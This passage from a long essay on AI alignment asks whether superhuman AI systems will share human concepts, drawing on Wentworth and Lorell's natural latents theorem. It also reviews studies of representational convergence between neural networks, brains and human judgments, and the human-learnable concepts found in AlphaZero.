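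A commenter on the post expected such an AI to switch to human concepts whenever it dealt with people, much as a physicist ignores relativity when answering a school mechanics question. Wentworth replied that it might not need to. It could simulate the consequences of each sound its loudspeaker might make, then make the sounds that would achieve its goal. In an exam, it might score better by predicting which answer the grader would mark as correct than by thinking about what the question means. He said he was playing devil's advocate and doesn't expect a strong AI to simulate the world at that level.

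Daniel Dennett's 1981 essay *True Believers* gives a good reason to share that expectation. It imagines Martians who can predict human affairs from physics alone. One of them overhears Mrs Gardner on the telephone with her husband, who is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour. She asks him to pick up some wine. A human listener predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian can reach the same answer only through an enormous calculation, and can't see how the human managed without one. Dennett thought that a Martian who knew only the physics would miss something real, because the husband could bring home the wine in countless physically different ways, and the human's prediction covers them all.

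Dennett made the idea more exact in *Real Patterns* (1991). A pattern exists in some data if the data can be described more briefly than by listing it piece by piece, perhaps with a few errors. His example was the Game of Life, a grid of squares that turn on and off by a simple rule. At each step, a square with exactly three neighbours on turns on, a square with exactly two stays as it is, and any other square turns off. Anyone can predict the grid perfectly by applying the rule to every square. But some arrangements of five squares, called gliders, travel diagonally across the grid, and an observer who spots one can say where it will be in a hundred steps without applying the rule, provided nothing gets in its way.

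Even a very powerful AI will be much smaller than the world it has to predict, so it will need summaries of this sort. The quantum-field AI is therefore a poor forecast. But the AI's summaries may differ from ours. Dennett accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same data, each tolerating different errors, and that no further fact would decide which had found the real pattern.

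People think about storms, but a standard numerical weather forecasting model predicts them without having a variable for a storm. It divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates the wind, temperature, pressure and moisture in each. Together these values describe the whole storm, and meteorologists find it afterwards by running another program that looks for features such as a centre of low pressure.

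One of Wentworth's readers expected much the same of powerful AI. The reader thought such systems would understand people perfectly well, but that any world model with far smaller errors than ours would have to use a different ontology. Yudkowsky's example of a realistic agent, which thinks in wings or in atoms depending on the task, doesn't settle whether a different ontology is necessary. He called this sort of world model a multi-level map and said nobody had proposed a way to do probability theory with one, even given unlimited computing power. Without such a theory, it is hard to say which levels a superhuman system would keep.

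Wentworth expects a superhuman AI to keep many of our concepts. He holds a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, that a wide range of minds in the same environment will arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts. He thinks Yudkowsky rejects it, at least where it matters, and that this one difference accounts for most of their disagreement about AI. He gives Yudkowsky's side a 10 to 20 per cent chance of being basically right.

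### Natural latents

The reply to the scale objection is that some summaries are useful to any predictor, whatever its computing power. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) identifies such summaries by giving conditions that guarantee one mind's concept can be recovered from another's.

A latent variable is something a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly. Take two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a latent variable N. It is a natural latent over those parts if it meets two conditions:

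- Mediation: once N is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | N) = P(X₁ | N) × P(X₂ | N).
- Redundancy: N can be worked out from either part alone, so N = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Temperature is the standard example. It satisfies redundancy because a thermometer gives nearly the same reading in any corner of a sealed tank of gas at equilibrium. It satisfies mediation because, once the temperature is known, the motion of molecules in one corner gives almost no information about the motion of those in another.

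We can check the conditions with a coin. Suppose we flip a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and get 310 heads (62 per cent) in the first 500 flips and 302 (60.4 per cent) in the second 500. For a coin anywhere near fair, the estimate of the bias from each half has a standard deviation of about 0.022, so either half gives nearly the same answer. If we already knew that the bias was 0.61, knowing that the first half had 310 heads would not help us predict the second. The bias therefore satisfies mediation exactly and redundancy approximately.

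Suppose a second observer never thinks about bias and instead models the distribution of metal in the coin and the motion of the thumb that flips it. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem applies to her if she gives the same probabilities as we do to every possible record of the flips, and if her variable, M, also makes the two halves independent. If our variable, N, is a natural latent, the theorem then guarantees that N is a function of M, so anyone who knew the value of M could in principle calculate N.

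The exact version has a short proof. Let *p* be the probability that N equals a particular number *n*, given some value of M. By redundancy, N equals *n* exactly when f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both equal *n*. The halves are independent given M, so the probability that both equal *n* is *p* × *p*. But this is the same event as N equalling *n*, so *p* = *p*², which means *p* is either 0 or 1. Knowing M therefore leaves no uncertainty about N.

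The two observers must make the same predictions because otherwise one of them might not expect f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) to match. The proof uses nothing else about how that observer thinks, so however strange an AI's concepts were, its model would still determine our natural latent if those concepts explained everything that linked the two parts.

The proof also never uses the fact that N satisfies mediation. That condition rules out trivial choices of N, such as a "concept" that always takes the same value and so can be worked out from anything. If M is a natural latent too, N's mediation lets the translation run both ways, so each variable is a function of the other.

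Conversely, Wentworth and Lorell show that the guarantee fails without redundancy. The second observer could use the complete record of the first half as her variable. This satisfies mediation, because knowing that record leaves no uncertainty about the first half. For the guarantee to hold, N must then be a function of the first half alone. She could also have used the second half, so N must be a function of that alone too.

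Real concepts meet the conditions only approximately, which the theorem allows. A bit is the uncertainty in one fair coin flip. If M has a mediation error of *a* bits and N has a redundancy error of at most *b* bits for each part, then knowing M leaves at most *a* + 2*b* bits of uncertainty about N. *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* gives a short proof from standard inequalities, without the diagrams that Wentworth and Lorell use.

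Their worked example uses two batches of 1,000 flips of the same coin, with every possible bias equally likely at the start. They ask whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. The second batch nearly always gives the same answer, and knowing its flips leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins very close to fair. The theorem implies that the coin's bias determines the answer to within about 0.12 bits.

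### Summaries that fail

Most summaries of the 1,000 flips don't do as well as the bias:

| Summary | Can we work it out from either half? | Are the halves independent once we know it? |
|---|---|---|
| The coin's bias | Nearly | Yes |
| Whether the coin favours heads | Nearly always | No |
| The total number of heads | No | No |
| The result of the 17th flip | Only from the first half | No |

Knowing that the coin favours heads leaves the halves linked, because a first half with 90 per cent heads still makes a high count in the second more likely. But the concept of a coin that favours heads passes the redundancy test well enough to be translated. The total's failure matters more. An observer who keeps only the bias, 0.61, and discards the record can predict further flips as well as anyone, but he can say only that the total was about 610, give or take 15. If somebody had wanted him to care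 whether the total was exactly 612, he couldn't work out from his model whether it was.

Redundancy is a demanding condition. A reader of *Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic Natural* gives the example of a cold room that fogs the mirror and gives you goose bumps. Once you know the temperature, you learn nothing more about your skin from the mirror. But you can't work out the exact temperature from either the mirror or your skin. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that whenever a loose natural latent like this exists, so does a stricter one that each observation determines. They later reported a fatal flaw in the proof.

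Perfect redundancy is rare in a noisy world. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) considers two people who see the same random bit, except that one time in a hundred the second person sees a fresh random bit instead. The two bits still share 0.955 of a bit of information, but no rule lets each person work out, from their own bit alone, an informative answer that is certain to match the other's.

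The companion post *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) works out how small the errors can be. Suppose Alice and Bob each watch equally many rolls of the same biased die. However many rolls Alice has seen, Bob's would give her roughly half a bit more information about the exact bias, because doubling the data halves the variance of her estimate. The post concludes that two observers with different views never hold quite the same concept, and that an AI's version of a shared concept will always differ a little from ours.

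How much this matters depends on what the missing information is about. In the die example, it is about decimal places finer than either observer can resolve, so the loss doesn't matter. But half a bit of uncertainty about whether a patient is alive would be disastrous. The theory measures the size of the gap between two concepts, but not what the missing information is about.

### What the two minds have to agree on

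The theorem also assumes that both minds divide the world into the same observable parts. This holds for the coin, since both observers see the same record. It is less clear that it holds for a person and a machine with different senses, because the machine may directly observe something the person can only infer.

The requirement that both minds make the same predictions is harder to meet, because we want a superhuman AI so that it can predict things we can't. In the discussion of *Natural Latents*, one reader reasoned that if approximate agreement were enough, there would have to be an approximate mapping between a superintelligence's concepts and ours for any part of the world that it was not much better than humanity at predicting. A co-author agreed, but warned that the theorem doesn't always hold when the agreement is only approximate.

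*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives the counterexample. Two agents consider a communication line that carries a million random bits. One is almost sure that the output copies the input. The other is almost sure that the line is broken and the output is unrelated to the input. Each gives the other's opinion a probability of about one in a million billion, so about 50 bits of evidence would be enough to change either one's mind. By a standard measure their predictions are only 50 bits apart, but their concepts differ by a million bits. The first agent's natural latent over the two ends of the line is the whole million-bit message, while the second agent's is empty because the ends have nothing in common.

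One might reply that the agents were never close, and the post concedes that their predictions are intuitively very different. It also gives a general bound, described there as mediocre, and another way of constructing the latents that brings the agents to within about 100 bits of agreement on what each value of the latent implies. One commenter doubted that anything needed repair. A short paper reporting one decisive experiment can change how neuroscientists divide up the brain, so perhaps a small update should be able to change a mind's concepts drastically.

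The commenter is probably right about neuroscientists, but that makes the theorem less useful for keeping an AI's goal in place, because ontological shifts are exactly when a little evidence reorganises much of the model. The theorem's guarantee is strongest where people and the machine predict equally well, and weakest where the machine has learned something important that people haven't.

The case that minds will converge on natural latents in practice is less formal. Wentworth and Lorell point out that a natural latent is the smallest variable that explains everything two parts have in common, so a mind that has to pass its predictions through a narrow channel should tend to find it. *Natural Latents The Math* similarly observes that a learner that sees nearly the same thing twice and generalises well must store the repeated information somehow. It also says that nobody knows which environments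 and agents lead to many natural latents. A superhuman system might have a wider channel, in which case it would still need summaries but would have less need of the smallest ones.

People do converge on similar concepts. Wentworth and Lorell note that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so a baby must already have sorted out most of what a word could refer to before hearing it. This is good evidence that human concepts aren't arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they are natural to every mind, because babies have the same kind of brain as the people who teach them. Wentworth and Lorell also cite signs of convergence between people and existing neural networks, though we would have to measure how far it lasts as machines improve. In the forum discussion, one of them added that anybody trying to apply the theory directly to large language models was probably very confused.

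### Diamonds, health and persons

Diamond fits the conditions better than anything else people might want an AI to care about. If you cut a diamond in two, X-rays will show the same lattice in each piece. The lattice doesn't explain everything the pieces share, since they also have the same impurities and crystal orientation, but translation needs only this redundancy. A mind that fully explained why the two pieces behave alike would have something in its model that determined the lattice, even if it had no word for diamond.

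Yudkowsky seems to agree about cases like this. In a comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he wrote that he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. In the same discussion, someone who had worked at his institute recalled that Yudkowsky had once been fairly optimistic about ontology identification, partly because carbon atoms in diamond are such a stable concept. The commenter wasn't sure whether Yudkowsky still was.

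Even here, the natural concept differs slightly from Yudkowsky's definition, which counts every carbon atom bonded to four other carbon atoms as diamond. The central carbon atom in a molecule of neopentane fits that definition, but neopentane is a gas at room temperature, and people wouldn't call it diamond. The redundant feature is a lattice that repeats across a whole stone, which excludes the atom in the gas. A diamond maximizer that followed one concept might fill the universe with something that the other excludes. Its goal also concerns the total amount of diamond. Like the total number of heads, this can't be learned from any small part of the whole, so the machine would have to find diamond place by place and add it up.

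The concept of health does less well. An infection often causes signs throughout a dog's body, such as fever, lethargy and loss of appetite, so a vet can detect it in several ways, but a small tumour in the spleen may cause no signs elsewhere for months. And even when we know that a dog is healthy, we can still learn something about its weight from its heart rate, because both depend on its size. "Healthy" looks more like a judgment that sums up many separate facts, some of them detectable only in a single organ. A machine could predict each of those facts without grouping them as a vet does. It might also group them by what it could do about them, and Yudkowsky expects an AI's concepts to differ more from ours the more they concern actions.

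For persons, the answer depends on what we use the concept for. Someone's language, memories and temperament are the same on any two ordinary days, so some information about a person is redundant across days, and a good predictor would track it. Wentworth and Lorell describe a general case, in which one component of a system stays fixed while the rest changes. The theory is encouraging if we want an AI to recognise Mrs Gardner from one day to the next.

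But people also use the word to mark whom they ought to care about. As Yudkowsky's example showed, observing a chimpanzee can't settle whether we ought to care about it, and Sellars would have said that the word was never purely a description. In his comment on Wentworth's post, Yudkowsky expected human and AI concepts to differ most when their boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. An AI might have no notion of "easy to understand", for example, because ease isn't a feature of the environment and the AI might have nothing like effort. It might instead sort problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them. He thinks human values depend heavily on the mind in this way.

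Wentworth replied a year and a half later that "easy for a human to understand" might well be a natural concept for any mind that had to predict humans. But he wouldn't expect an AI to use it as a human does, to guide its own thinking. Another commenter made a similar argument about values, saying that a mind can better predict how people will try to say what they want if it knows what they are trying to express. A third doubted that there was always anything definite to know. We can describe a thermostat as wanting its sensor, the room or the whole world to be at the right temperature, and nothing about the thermostat determines which description is correct. The commenter suggested that what humans want would be just as indefinite to a superintelligence.

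A reader of *Natural Latents* commented that people often care about things that typical sensor readings don't determine, even approximately. For example, an owner wants her dog to be content, but a dog in pain can look calm. The theorem can't guarantee that a concept will translate if the person using it couldn't infer it from the evidence.

### Finding the concept inside the model

Even when the theorem fully applies, it guarantees only that a function from the AI's variable to ours exists. In the proof that redundancy is necessary, for example, an observer whose variable is the raw record of 500 coin flips satisfies the theorem's conditions. The record determines the coin's bias to a good approximation, but she has no concept of bias. To make her care about the bias, someone would have to write the formula for calculating it from the record and then connect it to her motives.

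That formula takes one line for a coin. Wentworth worries that if human concepts aren't natural, the translation of one into an AI's internal language would be very long. Designers would then need great precision to install it, and any error could give the AI a goal about something else. A system that can predict whether people would call something a company evidently contains the information needed for the translation, so the commenter who trusted the AI to translate for itself had a fair point. But the system can make that prediction without having a goal that is about companies.

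Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this gap for language. They write that even if two agents use words for natural latents, the agents still have to work out which words go with which latents over which parts of the world. People can usually settle this by pointing and talking, but an engineer working with an opaque model may not know where to begin. Yudkowsky imagined a program that predicts a webcam's output by simulating a universe in which a civilisation arises and starts predicting the webcam. If the program represents diamonds at all, it does so in the thoughts of that civilisation, and nobody inspecting the code would know to look there.

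He also suggested a way to find diamond in a more readable model. Engineers who understood the model's format could search for a recognisable structure, such as objects that each have six of one kind of part and are joined to four similar objects in a tetrahedron. They wouldn't need to know beforehand which of the model's categories was diamond, and they could repeat the search whenever the model changed.

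Meteorologists do something like this when they track storms. They can do it because they built the grid and know what each number stands for. Even then, different tracking programs agree less on weak storms than on strong ones. The designers of a superhuman AI would probably have a model that is harder to read and a less clearly defined thing to look for, and they would need the search to succeed every time the model changed. A dog owner has never had to search her own mind for her concept of a dog, because she has been able to keep using it whenever her knowledge changed.

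## What happens to shared concepts when machines outperform people?

The theory of natural latents leaves open how far real machines share our concepts, and whether they will keep sharing them as they improve. Researchers have tried to measure this by comparing neural networks with one another, with recordings from brains and with people's behaviour. The best networks now outperform people on a few of the tasks used in these comparisons, which provides early, limited evidence about whether the resemblance lasts.

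### Comparing two sets of representations

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point. The coordinates from two networks can't be compared directly, so researchers compare the distances between points within each network. If one network puts a beagle near a spaniel and far from a teapot, they check whether the other does the same.

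One common measure counts shared neighbours. Suppose we have 1,024 photographs with captions, and we give the photographs to a vision network and the captions to a language network. For a photograph of a beagle, we list the ten photographs that the vision network places nearest to it. Then we list the ten captions that the language network places nearest to the beagle's caption. If three of the ten match, the beagle scores 0.3. More generally:

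score = average over all items of (number of shared neighbours ÷ *k*)

Here *k* is the number of neighbours on each list. Two networks with identical neighbours would score 1, and two unrelated ones would score about 0.01, because a neighbour on one list would have a 10 in 1,023 chance of also being on the other.

Other measures use all the distances. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distances between every pair of inputs in each system, then correlates the two lists. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) mostly reflects the main directions in which the points spread out.

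Comparing a network with a brain needs a different approach, since nobody can record from every neuron. Researchers usually take the network's responses to some pictures or sentences and find the weighted sum that best predicts a neuron's response to the same ones. They then test the prediction on new ones. People's behaviour is easier to compare. Researchers can ask people which of three pictures is the odd one out, or time how long they spend on each word of a story.

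### The case for convergence

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the best-known claim that networks are coming to represent the world in similar ways. They compared 78 vision networks and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks had similar representations, while the weak ones varied more. They then compared vision networks with language networks, using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more often it and the vision networks placed the same items close together, even when neither had learned from the other's kind of data.

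Huh and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so training on many tasks narrows the options. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and networks tend to find simple solutions. They call the supposed endpoint "platonic", after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances, and define it as a statistical model of the events that cause our observations.

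They also prove a version of the claim for an idealised world. Imagine a network that learns to judge whether two pictures come from nearby moments or unrelated ones. Under mild conditions, the best it can do is make the similarity of pictures *a* and *b* equal to this quantity, plus a constant:

log [ P(*a* and *b* occur together) ÷ (P(*a*) × P(*b*)) ]

Suppose that every event produces one picture and one caption, and that no two events share either. Any two captions then occur together exactly as often as their corresponding pictures, so a network trained on the captions learns the same similarities as one trained on the pictures.

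The proof depends on pictures and captions carrying the same information, and Huh and colleagues admit that they don't. No caption fully conveys a total solar eclipse, and it's hard to photograph a belief in freedom of speech. The measured agreement was also modest. The highest score between vision and language was 0.16, meaning the two networks shared, on average, between one and two of each item's ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether the rest of the gap was noise or a real difference.

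### The re-tests

Part of the trend came from the way similarity was measured. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that some scores rise with the size of a network even when the networks have no real similarity. If a network describes each of 1,000 pictures with 4,000 numbers, it has so many numbers that CKA will report some similarity to almost anything. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two ten-layer networks give them 100 chances to find a good match by luck, and two fifty-layer networks give them 2,500.

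To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and calculated the score again many times. They took a threshold, *t*, that only about one shuffled score in twenty exceeds, and rescaled the real score:

corrected score = (real score − *t*) ÷ (1 − *t*), or zero if the real score is below *t*

The correction reduces a raw score of 0.4 to 0.14 when the threshold is 0.3. Across 204 pairs of vision and language networks, it lowered the correlation between the CKA score and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The shared-neighbour score's correlation with capability stayed at about 0.85. The researchers concluded that networks increasingly agree about which things are near each other, but not about how far apart they are.

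In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubt that the networks agree in much detail even about neighbours. With only 1,024 pictures to choose from, two networks may pick the same neighbour for a car simply because the collection contains few other cars. In a larger collection, the vision network might pick a car photographed from the same angle while the language network picks a caption about the same model of car, and these choices don't match even though both are sensible.

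Enlarging the collection from 1,024 pairs to 15 million lowered the fraction of ten nearest neighbours that one vision network and one language network shared from 0.135 to 0.008, or about one shared neighbour for every twelve pictures. That is still far above chance, but identical representations would share all their neighbours in a collection of any size. Two vision networks, or two language networks, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. The vision and language networks still agreed when the measure counted the nearest one per cent of the collection as neighbours. They seem to share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently.

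Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the upward trend had continued in 55 language models, including recent ones. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the line fitted to the older models predicted the newer ones less accurately than the newer models' average would have. On two measures closer to plain text prediction, the trend partly continued. They held the vision network fixed, so a stronger one might have revealed more agreement, but the levelling-off appeared with all four sizes they tried.

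Studies differ on whether networks agree more about overall layout or about local neighbourhoods. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports strong agreement on overall layout and weaker agreement on neighbourhoods, whereas Gröger and colleagues found that neighbourhoods held up better. The first study compares language models with each other, and the second compares them with vision networks. Koepke and colleagues add that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about one per cent of the collection, so what Gröger and colleagues called local may have been rather coarse. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also notes that some of these measures compare distances and others only the identity of neighbours.

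Broad agreement is useful to someone who wants an AI to look after dogs, since "dog" is a broad category. But the human concept of a contented dog, or a dog in pain, depends on finer distinctions, where systems with different senses agree least. Most of this work also concerns still images and text. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), models that predict the results of actions are largely unexplored, and Yudkowsky expected the concepts used for such predictions to differ most from ours.

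### Vision past the human level

These comparisons involve only networks, not people. For a while, vision networks also became more similar to primates as they got better at recognising objects. They got better at predicting activity in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the primate visual pathway where neurons respond to whole objects.

Image recognition is usually tested on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that networks learn to sort into a thousand categories, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, compared 135 networks with recordings from 95 neurons in two monkeys. The networks that did best on ImageNet were worse at predicting the neurons' responses than some less accurate ones. A network with 74.3 per cent accuracy predicted them as well as one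 with 84.9 per cent. Each monkey saw only 14 pictures, and the electrodes were in regions known for responding to faces, so these recordings alone are weak evidence. But the same trend appeared in three other sets of recordings on Brain-Score, a public benchmark.

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, place the turning point on Brain-Score at about 70 per cent accuracy, where the best networks explained roughly half the variation in the neurons' responses. They then tested hundreds of networks on a version of ImageNet for which five people had spent a year labelling pictures. Of these, 111 networks performed within the human range and four did better. One of the four, EVA-02, released in 2023, predicted monkey neurons about as well as a small network from 2019.

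Linsley and colleagues also compared the parts of a picture that people consider important with the pixels that most affected each network's answer. The human maps came from an online game called ClickMe, in which players highlighted the parts of an image that they thought would help a student recognise the object. The best match, from a network of middling accuracy, captured about half the variation in the human maps. Above that level of accuracy, the match fell sharply because the networks relied more on features such as background textures and even labels within the picture.

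This may not be a difference in concepts. One person may recognise a neighbour's dog by its bark and another by its walk, and both have the same dog in mind. But if a network recognises dogs partly by the lawns they tend to stand on, whatever inside it produces the answer "dog" is partly a lawn detector. Designers who tied a motive to that part of the network would also tie it partly to lawns. They couldn't detect this from the network's ImageNet scores, because using lawns to recognise dogs improves those scores.

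The drift doesn't seem inevitable. In 2023 Linsley and colleagues trained six networks with a method they call the neural harmonizer, which adds a penalty whenever the pixels that influenced a network's answers differed from the ones people had highlighted. The harmonized networks predicted the activity of the monkeys' neurons better than any of the others, which suggests that the drift came mainly from the networks' training and much less from their design.

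### Reading and the language network

Language models show a similar reversal. A model gives each possible next word a probability, and we can convert the probability of the word that actually appears into a measure of surprise:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word, given the earlier words)

A word with a probability of one half carries 1 bit of surprisal, and a word with a probability of one in 1,024 carries 10. People read more slowly at surprising words, so a model with roughly human expectations should predict where they slow down. In earlier studies, better language models predicted these slowdowns better.

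Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested 17 models from three families, with about 124 million to 66 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They used two sets of human data, the reading times of 181 people on ten stories and the eye movements of 10 people reading newspaper editorials. Within every family, the smallest model predicted reading times best and each larger one did worse, although the larger ones predicted the text better.

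The larger models differed from human readers mainly on nouns and adjectives, especially names. Oh and Schuler think this is because the models were trained on so much text that they could easily predict names that slow a person down. A follow-up, *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023), found that most models matched human reading times best after training on about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Further training made them better at predicting text but less like human readers.

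This is a milder kind of divergence than the one in vision. A retired diplomat probably reads the name of an obscure foreign minister faster than her grandson does, but we wouldn't say they have different concepts of a foreign minister. Knowing more makes a reader's expectations differ from other people's even if she sorts things into the same categories.

Brain recordings don't settle the matter either. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) tested eight models at 34 points over about 300 billion tokens of training to see how well they predicted five sets of recordings from the language network, a group of regions, mostly on the left side of the brain, that respond much more to language than to music or arithmetic. Even untrained models did about half as well as trained ones. The fit rose quickly, peaked after about 2 to 8 billion tokens, and then levelled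 off or declined.

Early in training, a model's fit to the brain rose along with its skill at predicting words and its fit to human reading times. After about 2 billion tokens these links weakened, and in the larger models the fit to the brain and the fit to reading times began to move in opposite directions. AlKhamissi and colleagues took this as a sign that models that surpass people at predicting words use different mechanisms.

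But the language network may be the wrong place to look for a concept of a dog. The models' fit to that network tracked their grasp of grammar much more closely than their knowledge of the world, which kept growing long after the fit had levelled off. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) also found that knowledge of the world keeps improving after the main change in fit, which comes at around 10 billion tokens. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest comparing models with the brain regions used for reasoning and for thinking about other people's thoughts, which would be a more direct test of concepts.

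Some of the remaining resemblance seems to matter. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) describes an experiment in which sentences generated with a language model raised or lowered activity in people's language network, as one would expect if the model and the network share some structure. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) reports that models trained to lose their fit to brain recordings while keeping their ability to predict text did worse on linguistic tasks than otherwise similar models that kept the fit.

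### Training the structure back in

If better performance doesn't by itself make networks resemble people, designers might be able to add the resemblance. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, tried this with the odd-one-out task. They first adjusted one network so that the similarities it assigned to pictures matched people's answers on an existing set. They then used that network as a teacher to generate many artificial answers about ImageNet pictures, and trained other vision networks to match those answers.

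Then they collected new human answers at three levels of difference. The figures show how often networks picked the same picture as most people did, when guessing would be right a third of the time:

| Type of question | Before training (%) | After training (%) | Agreement among people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures from very different categories | 36–57 | 66–69 | 62 |
| Pictures from within one category | 46–63 | 59–63 | 66 |
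| Two pictures from one category, one from another | 70–94 | up to 93 | 89 |

The trained networks could beat the human figure because their answers were scored against the majority, and an individual often disagrees with the majority.

The broadest questions showed the largest improvement. Before training, one network placed lizards near plants and fruit, which often share their colours, textures and backgrounds, but after training it placed them near other animals. Two general-purpose models from Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as the better untrained vision networks and clearly worse than the trained ones. Learning from language as well as pictures therefore hadn't fixed the problem.

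In 32 of 40 comparisons, the training also made the networks better at learning a new category from a single example. At this level of ability, then, human-like structure doesn't conflict with good performance.

That is probably the most encouraging result here for someone who wants to tie an AI's goals to human concepts. The method works because people can answer the questions, such as which of a lizard, a cat and a lemon is the odd one out. If a machine divides up the world by differences that people can't detect, people can't give the answers needed to build a teacher.

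### AlphaZero and the grandmasters

Chess offers a purer case of superhuman skill. DeepMind's program AlphaZero became far stronger than any person by playing against itself. It studied no human games, so it could not have copied its concepts from them.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to look for human concepts in AlphaZero. A probe is a simple formula that estimates something, such as how safe the king is, from the activity in one part of a network. If the estimates are accurate, that part of the network contains the information in an accessible form. The researchers tested for a broad range of human chess concepts at different depths of the network and stages of its training, and showed where and when many of them appeared. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who worked on the study, also examined how AlphaZero's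 opening play developed.

This is good evidence that some human concepts are useful to any strong player, as we would expect if those concepts are natural. It doesn't show that the program relies on them, because a probe can find information that a network carries but makes little use of. Similarly, a record of 500 coin flips contains information about the coin's bias whether or not anyone calculates it.

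In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) asked whether AlphaZero had concepts that people lacked. They extracted candidate concepts from its internal activity and chose chess positions that illustrated each one. Four top grandmasters tried to solve such positions, studied AlphaZero's choices, and tried again. All four improved. The researchers concluded that AlphaZero has some knowledge that people don't yet have but can learn.

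Four players are a small sample, and a grandmaster may pick up a better move without learning the concept behind it. The researchers also kept only the concepts they could teach to another version of the network, so the grandmasters were never shown any AlphaZero concepts that can't be taught this way. The study shows that people can learn some superhuman concepts, but not what share of them people can learn.

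The difficulty that worried de Blanc and Yudkowsky also doesn't arise in chess. However much AlphaZero learns, the board will still have 64 squares, and it will never discover that bishops are made of smaller parts. Its programmers didn't have to find a concept of winning inside the network, or attach a goal to any of the human concepts there, because an ordinary program can use the rules of chess to check who has won.

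### Words for machine concepts

If machines have useful concepts that people lack, ordinary language may not be enough to describe them. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes inventing new words. Some would name human concepts precisely enough to teach to a machine, and others would name machine concepts that people need to learn. A good new word would be general enough to reuse and specific enough to convey something definite.

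They tried two new words as a demonstration. One, for length, let them control how long a language model's answers were, and the other, for diversity, let them get more varied answers from it. People already understood both concepts and could check them by reading the output. A word for something that only the machine can recognise is a harder case. The grandmasters came close to this, but they were already experts and could see in the game whether an idea worked.

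A new word also needs something to determine what it refers to. If people teach it by examples, they meet the qua problem again, since any set of long answers is also a set of answers with many commas. Users who got unexpected results could add examples until the word worked as they wanted, but if the concept went beyond human understanding, they might not notice that anything was wrong. So new words could help people talk to a machine about concepts they partly share, and might even give designers something to attach a goal to, but someone would still have to confirm that the word refers to the intended thing.

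### Similarity and reference

Nearly all the networks in these experiments, apart from AlphaZero, learned from photographs people had chosen to take or text people had written. Even AlphaZero learned a game that people invented, with pieces that people can see. This makes the networks more likely to resemble people, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who want human-like machines may have produced some of the convergence. A system that learned mainly from instruments that record what no person can sense might have much less in common with us.

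The networks are also superhuman only at some tasks. EVA-02 labels photographs more accurately than five careful people, but it doesn't understand dogs better than a vet. The language models in the reading studies predict the next word better than people do, but most would fail a school exam. They are also much weaker than the best systems of late 2026. None of the networks has gone through an ontological shift that would test whether its concepts survive, so the decline in resemblance may continue in more capable systems, or it may reflect how engineers happened to train these networks.

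Every comparison also depends on someone knowing in advance which items correspond. The neighbour score is meaningful only because the researchers know which caption belongs to which picture, and the similarity disappeared when Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs. Matching items is easy for dogs and teapots, but most of the problem is working out what in the machine corresponds to a concept that matters to people and has no agreed examples, such as a good life for a dog.

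Philosophers have criticised the inference from similar representations to a shared reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts the similarity but calls the Platonic explanation for it unmotivated. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that without an account of what fixes a representation's content, apparent convergence may be partly spurious correlation. The shuffling test partly answers this by showing that the agreement between neighbours is too great to be luck, but it doesn't show what the representations are about.

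Similarity scores can't show whether two concepts refer to the same things. In Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, the speaker on Earth and her double would agree about which liquids are alike, so their similarity scores would match perfectly even if their words referred to different liquids. In the same way, a network could agree with people about every photograph of a dog while its concept referred to the photographs rather than to dogs. The network may only ever have had to predict photographs, and these tests contain only photographs.

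## How much of a human concept is built in by evolution?

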